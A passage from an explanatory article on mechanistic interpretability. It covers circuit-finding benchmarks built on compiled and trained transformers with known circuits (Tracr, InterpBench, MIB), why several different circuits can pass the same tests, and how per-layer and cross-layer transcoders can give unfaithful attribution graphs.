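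It is also hard to say how much feature visualization contributed, because the researchers had weights, photographs and drawn curves as well as optimized images. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compares the optimized images to variable names in a computer program, because they suggest what a unit does and provide some evidence for it but aren't decisive. That seems a fair description here. The curve detectors are also a favorable case, because they lie near the input and respond to something people can easily draw. Even so, the team took months to understand them, after expecting to need a week.

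### Newer studies of the same units

No one appears to have published a similar handwritten replacement for part of an image network in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have more recently questioned whether single units are the right parts to visualize. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed gaps between the preferred orientations of the ten curve detectors, and partly explained them by other units that respond to two orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve features that filled gaps. The autoencoders also separated some units that respond to several things into simpler features.

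*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that even this account divides a continuous representation into separate pieces. Its method learns blocks of several directions instead of single directions. One block responded to curves at every orientation, and the position within the block indicated which way the curve faced, while each unit or autoencoder feature covered only a narrow range of orientations. The older pictures of curves can still be accurate for the units they describe, but a researcher who looked at them one at a time could miss that the layer represents orientation as a continuous range.

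## Transformers built to contain a known circuit

Cammarata and colleagues wrote their curve circuit by hand after months of studying a trained network. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and build a transformer that carries it out. They can then run a circuit-finding method on the transformer and compare the circuit it finds with the correct one, much as *AttributionLab* used a hand-set image network to check attribution maps.

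A transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a small neural network that processes each token separately. Every head and MLP reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. The circuits in this section consist of these components and the edges between them. An edge means that a later component uses an earlier one's output. Circuits made of transcoder features need separate tests.

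### From a program to weights

RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, has only operations that a transformer can perform. Some calculate a new value at each position from values already there. Others select a set of positions and average a value over them. This short program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
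so_far     = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

The first line gives each position a 1 if its token is x and a 0 otherwise. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third averages is_x over the selected positions. For the input "x a x b", is_x is 1, 0, 1, 0 and the output is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns such a program into weights. It works out which values each variable can take and gives each variable a separate part of the residual stream. It turns each calculation at a single position into an MLP, and each pair of select and aggregate operations into an attention head. It places every component in a later layer than the components it depends on.

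The compiled version of this program has two layers. The first layer's MLP reads the token and writes is_x into an empty place in the residual stream. An attention head in the second layer does the averaging. It gives each pair of positions a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Tracr sets the head's parameters so that scores are high for the current and earlier positions and low for later ones. At the third position of "x a x b", the first three positions each get a weight of about 1/3 and the fourth gets almost none, so the head outputs (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

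The correct circuit follows from the program. The token feeds the first MLP, and the second-layer head uses that MLP's output and the positions. The program doesn't need the first layer's attention or the second layer's MLP, so Tracr sets their weights to zero.

### Training a network to use the circuit

Those zeros make the circuit too easy to find. A method that listed the components with nonzero weights would get a perfect score here but be useless on a trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that most activations in a compiled transformer are also zero, and that its features never share directions in the residual stream, whereas features in trained models are thought to do so. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream to make it more realistic, but the unused components still did nothing.

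InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, is a set of 86 small transformers trained from scratch to use known circuits, nearly all of which come from RASP programs. The training method extends one by Geiger and colleagues and relies on interchange interventions. To perform one, the researchers run a network on a base input b but replace one component's output with what that component would have produced on a source input s.

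The program determines the expected result. Suppose the base is "x a x b" and the source is "a x a a". Replacing the base's is_x values with the source's changes them from 1, 0, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 0, 0, so the program's output becomes 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. If the new transformer has learned the circuit, making the same replacement in its first MLP will have the same effect.

Write P(b; V ← s) for the compiled transformer's output when component V takes its value from s, and T for the transformer in training. The correct output for b is y. Training reduces three losses, each of which measures the gap between two outputs:

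- interchange loss: the gap between P(b; V ← s) and T(b; V′ ← s), where V′ is the component of T matched to V
- strictness loss: the gap between y and T(b; U ← s), where U is a component of T outside the circuit
- behavior loss: the gap between y and T(b), with no replacement

Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss because a network can satisfy the other two losses and still use components outside the circuit. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 and one unit does that. Two spare units carry x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. For x = 1 the output is 5, which is correct. Replacing the first unit's value with its value for x = 4 gives 14, which is also correct. But replacing the value of the spare unit that carries x with its value for x = 4 gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. The output should have stayed at 5, because that unit is outside the circuit.

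In transformers trained without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often affected the output. The 16 models in the main evaluation, trained with this loss, passed both kinds of replacement test on all the validation data, and their components outside the circuit had almost no effect when Gupta and colleagues replaced them one at a time.

In the transformer trained on the frac_prevs program, replacing the output of a component outside the circuit with its output on another input changed at most 9% of the model's outputs, but setting the output of one such head to zero changed 43%. This may be because the strictness loss allows a component to add a constant to the residual stream. The constant is the same for every input, so replacement preserves it, but zeroing removes it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers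 consider zeroing unreliable.

They also ablated every component outside the circuit at once. Only 29% of the frac_prevs model's outputs were then within 0.1 of the right value, and 84% were within 0.25. Both margins are large for a fraction between 0 and 1. Training had replaced only one outside component at a time. So even the correct circuit can do badly on a test that removes everything else.

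The evidence that these transformers resemble ordinary ones is fairly limited. Gupta and colleagues show that the weights in one matrix have nearly the same distribution as in an ordinarily trained network, but shuffling the matrix would preserve that distribution and destroy the circuit. In a more useful test, they ablated the components that a circuit-finding method had rejected. The effect on accuracy in InterpBench models was closer to the effect in ordinary models than the effect in compiled models was.

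### Precision, recall and faithfulness

When the circuit is known, researchers can count how many edges a method gets right. Precision is the share of returned edges that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's edges that the method returns. Suppose a transformer has 20 possible edges, 5 of which belong to the circuit. A method ranks all 20, and the circuit's edges come 1st, 2nd, 4th, 6th and 12th.

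| Edges kept | Correct edges among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 6 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 12 | 5 | 5/12 = 0.42 | 5/5 = 1.00 |

Both numbers depend on how many edges the method keeps. To avoid choosing a cutoff, researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The example has 5 correct and 15 incorrect edges, which make 75 pairs of one correct and one incorrect edge. The method ranks the correct edge higher in 65 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 65/75 = 0.87. This makes the method look considerably better than its result at the right circuit size, where it finds three of the five correct edges.

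An ordinary language model has no such answer key, so researchers instead keep the proposed circuit, ablate the rest and measure how much of the model's behavior survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how much higher the network scores the right answer than the answer to an altered prompt. N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If m is 3 for the full network, 2 for the circuit and −1 for the fully ablated network, the faithfulness is 3/4.

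Mueller and colleagues calculate faithfulness, f, for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plot it against size. They summarize the curve with two scores. The first is the area under the curve, where higher is better, and the second is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, where lower is better. If a circuit leaves out components that push the model toward wrong answers, f can exceed 1, which improves the first score and worsens the second.

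### How circuit-finding methods ranked

Gupta and colleagues compared methods of four main types:

- ACDC tries removing each edge in turn and leaves it out if the output hardly changes.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each edge.
- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradients over several intermediate steps.
- Subnetwork probing learns which components or edges to keep, with a penalty for keeping many.

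ACDC did significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG. Plain EAP did poorly. A randomly chosen ACDC result beat a randomly chosen result from component-level subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison had found these two methods about equally good, but it relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be wrong. When Gupta and colleagues examined one such circuit in the language model GPT-2 small, some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it.

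Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks because the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 16 models, though, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. They also found that gradients in InterpBench models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores. This could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they wouldn't have on ordinary networks.

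Mueller and colleagues trained another transformer with a known circuit and tested methods on it and on ordinary language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so lower is better.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Area, GPT-2 small | Area, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
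|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean activations as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, activations from an altered prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Exact edge patching makes each replacement and measures its effect, which EAP only estimates. It did best on GPT-2 small, but on the known circuit it did worse than random scores, tending to rank correct edges below incorrect ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on too few examples, since it is slow, and because measuring edges one at a time can miss the effects of changing several together. The second explanation applies to EAP too, so it can't explain the difference between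 the two methods' results.

The ranking of the two versions of EAP also reverses between GPT-2 small and the known circuit. On GPT-2 small, using activations from an altered prompt gave much better faithfulness than using mean activations. Mueller and colleagues attribute this partly to the faithfulness test, which also replaces activations with ones from an altered prompt. On the known circuit, where the score counts edges, mean activations did slightly better. That fits their explanation, but the known-circuit results cover a single model, and random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.50, so small differences in these results are weak evidence.

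### Additions to the benchmark in 2026

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a neural network on transformers with known circuits to predict the circuits of new transformers. To get more examples, they applied Gupta and colleagues' training method to 30 candidate programs from TracrBench, a collection of RASP programs.

Only 8 of the 30 programs passed a basic check. For 21, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behavior on new inputs, and one did not compile within the time limit. The method evidently can't turn every program into a usable test model, at least not without more tuning. The programs that passed may be easier to learn, in which case the benchmark would underrepresent harder algorithms.

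InterpBench also has fewer distinct circuits than models. Tan and colleagues dropped 48 of its models because they had the same circuits as eight others, and one more because the released version was defective. An average over all its models would therefore count a few circuits many times.

On 16 transformers held out from training, the ranking of methods depended on the AUROC calculation. With circuits of ten fixed sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median, followed by the paper's own two methods at 0.950 and 0.946. With every possible cutoff, ACDC came first at 0.979, followed by EAP-IG at 0.975 and plain EAP at 0.960.

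These high values hide many errors because the median correct circuit contained only 5.7% of the edges. When each method could return no more edges than the correct circuit had, ACDC had the best median precision, 0.71, and EAP had the best median recall, 0.59. Even on these small transformers, the methods typically missed at least two fifths of the circuit.

Finding a circuit also does not establish what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labeled the roles of 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits. In the frac_prevs circuit, for example, the MLP is an "indicator" and the head is an "aggregator". They then let AI agents run experiments on each circuit. The best agent chose the right one of five labels for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label.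 The best score for written descriptions was 0.59 out of 1. The agents often formed reasonable hypotheses but tested them badly, for example with incomplete plans or code that failed to run.

### Several circuits can pass the same tests

A method that better preserves a model's behavior is not necessarily better at finding its known circuit. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, component-level subnetwork probing preserved behavior better than their trained predictor did, but it was worse at ranking the correct edges. The method may have made mistakes, or the model may contain several circuits that each reproduce its behavior. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of such a model, a network that copies its input to two units.

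Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example simple enough to check by hand. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It computes six intermediate values:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The output is the XOR of all six values. Equal values cancel, so the output is always x₂. If removing a node means leaving it out of the XOR, 16 of the 64 possible sets of nodes give the right output for every input.

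Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit, but Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal":

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
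| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

A method that starts from the full network and removes one node at a time, as ACDC does with edges, would remove only v₆, whatever order it tried them in, and return the other five nodes, although v₁ alone is enough. Even subset-minimality doesn't give a unique answer, because v₁ alone and four pairs of nodes all satisfy it.

We know everything about this network, so missing information can't explain the disagreement. v₁ suits a researcher who wants the shortest way to predict the output, but one who wants to know what would happen if a fault changed v₂ needs a larger circuit, because flipping v₂ alone flips the output.

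The strictness loss in InterpBench penalizes this kind of dependence. If the base input is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 0), replacing v₂ changes the output from 0 to 1, so v₂ can't be outside the circuit. The same kind of test shows that none of the first five nodes can be left out. Interventions can therefore remove much of the ambiguity if researchers also intervene on the parts they left out of the circuit.

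Trained networks can have the same ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively and found that many different circuits reproduced the behavior. A replication trained a network on XOR with two hidden layers of two units each and tried every possible circuit. Several sets of units gave the right answer for all four inputs, and many of these sets were not subsets of one another. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections did not identify a unique circuit, because some circuits tied for the fewest but used different connections.

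The researchers added noise to the inputs and also tried larger values, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1), but neither test clearly separated the two leading circuits. In a second network, trained almost without noise, one circuit was more robust to noisy inputs, while another did better on the larger values. An exhaustive search isn't feasible for a language model, so a researcher who finds one faithful circuit usually can't say how many others there are. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues (2026) that deliberately searched large language models for circuits with little overlap and found different ones that support the same task.

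One response is to check every step of an explanation as well as its output. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) requires that a proposed program match the network after each step, and that replacing part of the network with the corresponding part of the program rarely change the output. It checks sequences of steps as well as single ones because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong for 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong for up to half of them.

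These conditions rule out explanations that reach the right output through the wrong steps, but more than one explanation can satisfy them. In the six-node example, the explanation "copy x₂ to v₁ and output v₁" would pass if the replacement set the other five nodes to zero. Palumbo and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary but perhaps not always sufficient. Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit agrees with a small vision network over a continuous region of inputs, not just on the inputs tested, but two different circuits could both have such a proof.

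### How extraction choices change the result

If several circuits are acceptable, details of the search can determine which one a researcher reports. Sheng and Fu studied this in transformers that have about 416 million weights and predict the next step of short logical proofs. They knew the rules of the proofs but not the networks' mechanisms, so they could test whether conclusions about circuits were stable, not whether the circuits were correct.

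They compared an ordinary network with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each network, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.67, equivalent to two lists of ten sharing eight heads.

Nearly all of this overlap came from how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software always chose the lowest-numbered ones, so it tended to choose the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the circuits and scores were unchanged. A researcher who saw only the original overlap could have concluded that the two networks share a mechanism.

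Groups of connections overlapped by 0.16, barely more than the 0.155 expected by chance. Extracting a circuit twice from the same network gave an overlap of about 0.8, only slightly more than the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size.

Some conclusions were much more stable. For proofs that combine two or more rules, Sheng and Fu identified components that were in the circuit for the combined proof but not in the circuits for the separate rules. Ablating these components in the sparse network lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher. This is good evidence that the components matter specifically for combining rules, and it doesn't depend on the circuit being the only possible one.

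Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted a circuit, what cutoff they used, how they broke ties, and how much overlap they would expect by chance.

### What knowing the construction settles

The construction of a compiled transformer determines what every component computes and which components can affect the output. An InterpBench transformer is instead trained so that each matched component behaves as the program predicts when researchers swap its value. This training doesn't determine how the component produces that value or what constants the other components add.

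The known circuit can also include parts that do almost nothing. In one of the 16 main models, replacing a circuit component almost never changed the output. A method that left this component out would score lower on recall, even though the circuit it found would arguably describe the trained network better than the official one.

The construction also leaves open the level of detail. In the frac_prevs program, positions determine where the head attends, and is_x provides the values it averages. InterpBench's scoring merges these two uses into a single connection to the head. A method that wrongly identified is_x as determining where the head attends would therefore get full credit for that edge. This error might not matter to someone who wanted only a list of the relevant components, but the description of the algorithm would be wrong.

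Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that methods which fail on it will not be faithful on the most advanced language models. This is plausible when a method fails because of its logic, such as ignoring the combined effect of two edges, but less convincing when it fails because of unusually small gradients, which an ordinary model may not have. It is also hard to extrapolate from success on InterpBench, because each of its transformers performs a single task and, by Khan and colleagues' count, the average circuit has only about two components.

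## Attribution graphs tested on networks whose steps are known

InterpBench tests whether a method finds the right attention heads and MLPs. An attribution graph gives more detail, showing individual features inside the MLPs and how they affect one another on a given prompt. These features come from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the MLPs. A transcoder may produce the right outputs by different steps, in which case the graph would show steps the model doesn't take. Researchers have looked for this problem in two tiny networks whose steps they chose, and in a mechanism of GPT-2 small that an earlier team had worked out.

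### Transcoders

A transcoder reads the same input x as an MLP and predicts the MLP's output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the version that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda studied in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), it has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, with an encoder that turns x into feature activations z and a decoder that turns z into the prediction TC(x). Training minimizes

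‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

A transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder only in its training target, which is the MLP's output instead of x. It can therefore replace the MLP's computation, rather than describe what a layer's activations contain as a sparse autoencoder does.

The benefit is that the effect of one feature on another becomes easy to compute. If feature i is in an earlier layer than feature j, its direct contribution to feature j at the same token is

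zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here dᵢ is the vector that feature i adds to the residual stream when active, and eⱼ is the direction that activates feature j. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. With sparse autoencoders, the effect would pass through the MLP's own neurons, and its size would change from prompt to prompt.

A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP, so a model needs one for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If aₖ is the list of feature activations at layer k, the prediction for layer ℓ is

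ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) aₖ, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter, because language models often carry the same concept through many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced the whole path with features in layer 1.

### Building a graph for one prompt

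Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder and substitute it for all the MLPs. Small errors in the resulting replacement model build up from layer to layer. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

They therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, and the factors by which its normalization steps rescale its activations. The corrected copy, or local replacement model, uses these recorded values instead of computing its own. They also add an error term for each layer and token, equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction. The copy's activations and outputs then match the original's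 exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

With attention and normalization fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of what comes before it. The arrow from node s to node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s. The factor w(s→t) adds up every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through attention heads. Suppose a feature receives one arrow from a feature with activation 2 and connection 0.5, another from a feature with activation 3 and connection −0.2, and 0.3 from an error term. Its total input is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph accounts for them.

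Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the last step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the arrows' weights and rescale the weights entering each node so that they add up to 1. They multiply these shares along every path to the output and add up the products. If the output receives 3/4 of its input from feature B, and B receives half of its input from feature A, then A's influence through B is 3/8. By default they keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which removes about 90% of the nodes.

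The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so a person usually groups similar features and labels the groups. In one of the paper's examples, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the simplified graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote that word's first letter, and these lead to "DAG".

The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't explain them. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by looking for what followed "Aunt" the first time. For a prompt like this, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model had found it.

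The error terms guarantee that the corrected copy matches the original model exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would give an exact match, because the error terms would supply every MLP output. Small error terms are better evidence, but a transcoder can predict an MLP's outputs accurately on its training data while calculating them differently. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for calculating outputs in the same way as the original model, and they test for it by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph.

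### A feature for a repeated data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can go wrong on a network with a single layer. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

For xᵢ = −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the same units as the network, two for each input.

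Olah then made one data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature of the form

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, p·x is 3 at the repeated point, so the activation is 1 and the feature outputs exactly p. For an input with a single 1, p·x is at most 1 and the feature is off. The features that normally handle the first three inputs had also changed so that they no longer activated on p.

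The network has no unit for p, so the transcoder memorized something the network didn't. Both give the right answer at p, but they differ if the first input falls from 1 to 0.9. The network then outputs 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three numbers. The value of p·x is 2.9, so if only the memorized feature is active, the transcoder outputs 0.9 for all three. A graph for p would connect all three inputs to all three outputs through one feature, whereas each output in the network depends on only one input.

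This kind of false feature appears only if the training data repeats a point and training penalizes the number or strength of active features. The penalty favors a memorized feature because it replaces three ordinary ones on the repeated point. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether such features appeared.

Ordinary text contains many repeated passages, such as software licenses, so the first condition probably holds for language models too. But language models also memorize passages, so a transcoder that memorizes the same passage may be faithful. Finding such a feature in a language model therefore doesn't show whether the model or only the transcoder memorized the text.

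### Jacobian matching

The proposed remedy uses the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the network's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the values above, the memorized feature gives ones in all nine entries, so six entries are wrong even though the output is right.

Olah adds a penalty for this difference to the training loss:

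‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating both tables in full would take a great deal of compute for a large layer. It takes much less to pick a random direction v and compare how the two outputs change after a small step along it, which on average measures the same difference. In the toy problem, this removed the memorized feature, although the features for the first three inputs were still slightly off.

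A transcoder could satisfy the new penalty unhelpfully by learning features with large weights but very negative biases. These features would be barely active, so they would add little to the sparsity penalty, but they would still have steep slopes. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active features reduces the advantage of this solution.

A perfect match may not be desirable. If a language model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, the Jacobian contains one large effect for that feature and nine small ones for the others. Olah considers the small effects a byproduct of sharing neurons and thinks a transcoder needn't reproduce them, so nobody knows how close the match should be.

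Readers are meant to treat the note's results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and to have low confidence in all its claims. The example proves that a transcoder can be accurate on its training data and still use the wrong steps, but not how often this happens in language models. Olah also points out that the steps can diverge only so far when each transcoder must predict the correct result of a single layer. This safeguard is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, because a later layer's output can come from features that read the residual stream several layers earlier.

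### A two-step calculation reduced to one step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this weakness on a network with weights set by hand. It has two MLP layers and no attention, and it computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

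g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Either e or f is 1 when a and b differ, and both are 0 when they are equal. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For the input (1, −1, −1, 1), e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. For (1, −1, 1, 1), e is again 1, but h = ReLU(1 − 1 − 1) = 0 because c and d are equal.

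| a, b, c, d | e | f | g | h | i | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | True |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

Each of the nine values has its own place in the residual stream, so the mechanism is known for certain. The inputs determine e through h, which determine i.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 possible features per layer on all 16 inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four corresponded to the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and the other four detected cases in which one of the XORs was false. Together they formed a lookup table that produced i directly from a, b, c and d. An attribution graph based on this transcoder would have no arrows from e, f, g or h to i, although the network computes i from only those four.

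Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and they kept the two steps. Their second-layer features responded only to e, f, g and h, and were active only when the expression was true. The design did not force this result, because a, b, c and d were still present in the residual stream and the second-layer features could have used them.

### Why the shortcut is cheap

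The sparsity penalty of Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder adds up a cost for each feature:

λ tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a)

The constant c is unrelated to the network's third input, and a is the feature's activation. ‖W_dec‖ is the length of all the feature's output vectors joined into one long vector. Suppose a first-layer feature with an activation of 1 produces e = 1 and h = 1, which requires an output vector of length √2. With a second output vector of length 1, it can also produce i = 1. The joined vector then has length √(2 + 1) ≈ 1.73, whereas using a separate second-layer feature for i would give a total length of √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41.

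The tanh function levels off for large values, so a strongly active feature can gain another output vector with almost no added penalty. More generally, if one feature has N output vectors of equal length, the length of their concatenation grows as √N, while the total length for N separate features grows as N. The reconstruction loss doesn't correct for this, because it depends only on the predicted outputs.

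The number of active features doesn't explain the shortcut in the small network, though. Each of the five neurons is active on a quarter of the inputs, so a transcoder that copied them would average 1.25 active features, compared with about 2 for the learned lookup table. The lookup table could still have a lower penalty, because the penalty also depends on activation strengths and vector lengths. Alternatively, training may have failed to find the solution with the lowest penalty.

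### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

If the penalty favors shortcuts, cross-layer transcoders for language models should rely heavily on features in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. The team trained the per-layer transcoders jointly to make the comparison fair, and these still had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

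They also built graphs for dozens of prompts with existing transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the positive contribution to the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the layers contributed about equally. These results fit the prediction but don't prove the cross-layer graphs are wrong. Cross-layer transcoders are designed to represent a persistent feature only once, at the layer where it first appears, which would also move contributions to early layers.

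A case study gives more specific evidence by examining how the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT License, a widely used software license. The per-layer graph for this prediction included features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a made-up license. So they seem to represent something the model uses beyond this one memorized passage.

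The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer graph, in which early features for individual words led almost directly to the answer. Someone who saw only that graph would conclude that the model had simply memorized the license. The per-layer graph suggests that general grammar features also contributed. Lange and colleagues acknowledge they don't know the true mechanism, and that the intermediate steps might be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. The suppression experiment makes this less likely for the verb features, but doesn't confirm the rest of the graph.

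Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a possible example in their Copenhagen prompt. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph lacked this exchange. They wrote that if the original model also works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

### Objections to the test

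One reader of an early version of the work argued that the XOR test should include inputs other than 1 and −1. If the lookup table is a different mechanism, the network and the transcoder should give different outputs for some of those other inputs. The test as described used the same 16 inputs for training and evaluation, so it couldn't reveal such a difference.

Lange called the suggestion interesting and said it might also work on language models, but argued that faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs. For example, two models could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The reader answered that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

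In the XOR network, the difference affects predictions even on familiar inputs. If e is set to 0 after the first layer on the input (1, −1, −1, 1), the second-layer neuron i gives ReLU(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 0 instead of 1. The lookup table still predicts 1, because its i doesn't depend on e. The table is enough for predicting the network's answers on the 16 inputs, but it gives the wrong answer about what would happen if an intermediate step failed.

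Another reader suggested that a faithful transcoder with one layer of features might exist, since a single wide layer can compute the same function. Lange replied that this was impossible because the network takes two steps. Lange's reply is right if the graph is meant to show those steps, even though a one-layer version could match every output.

### Changes to cross-layer training

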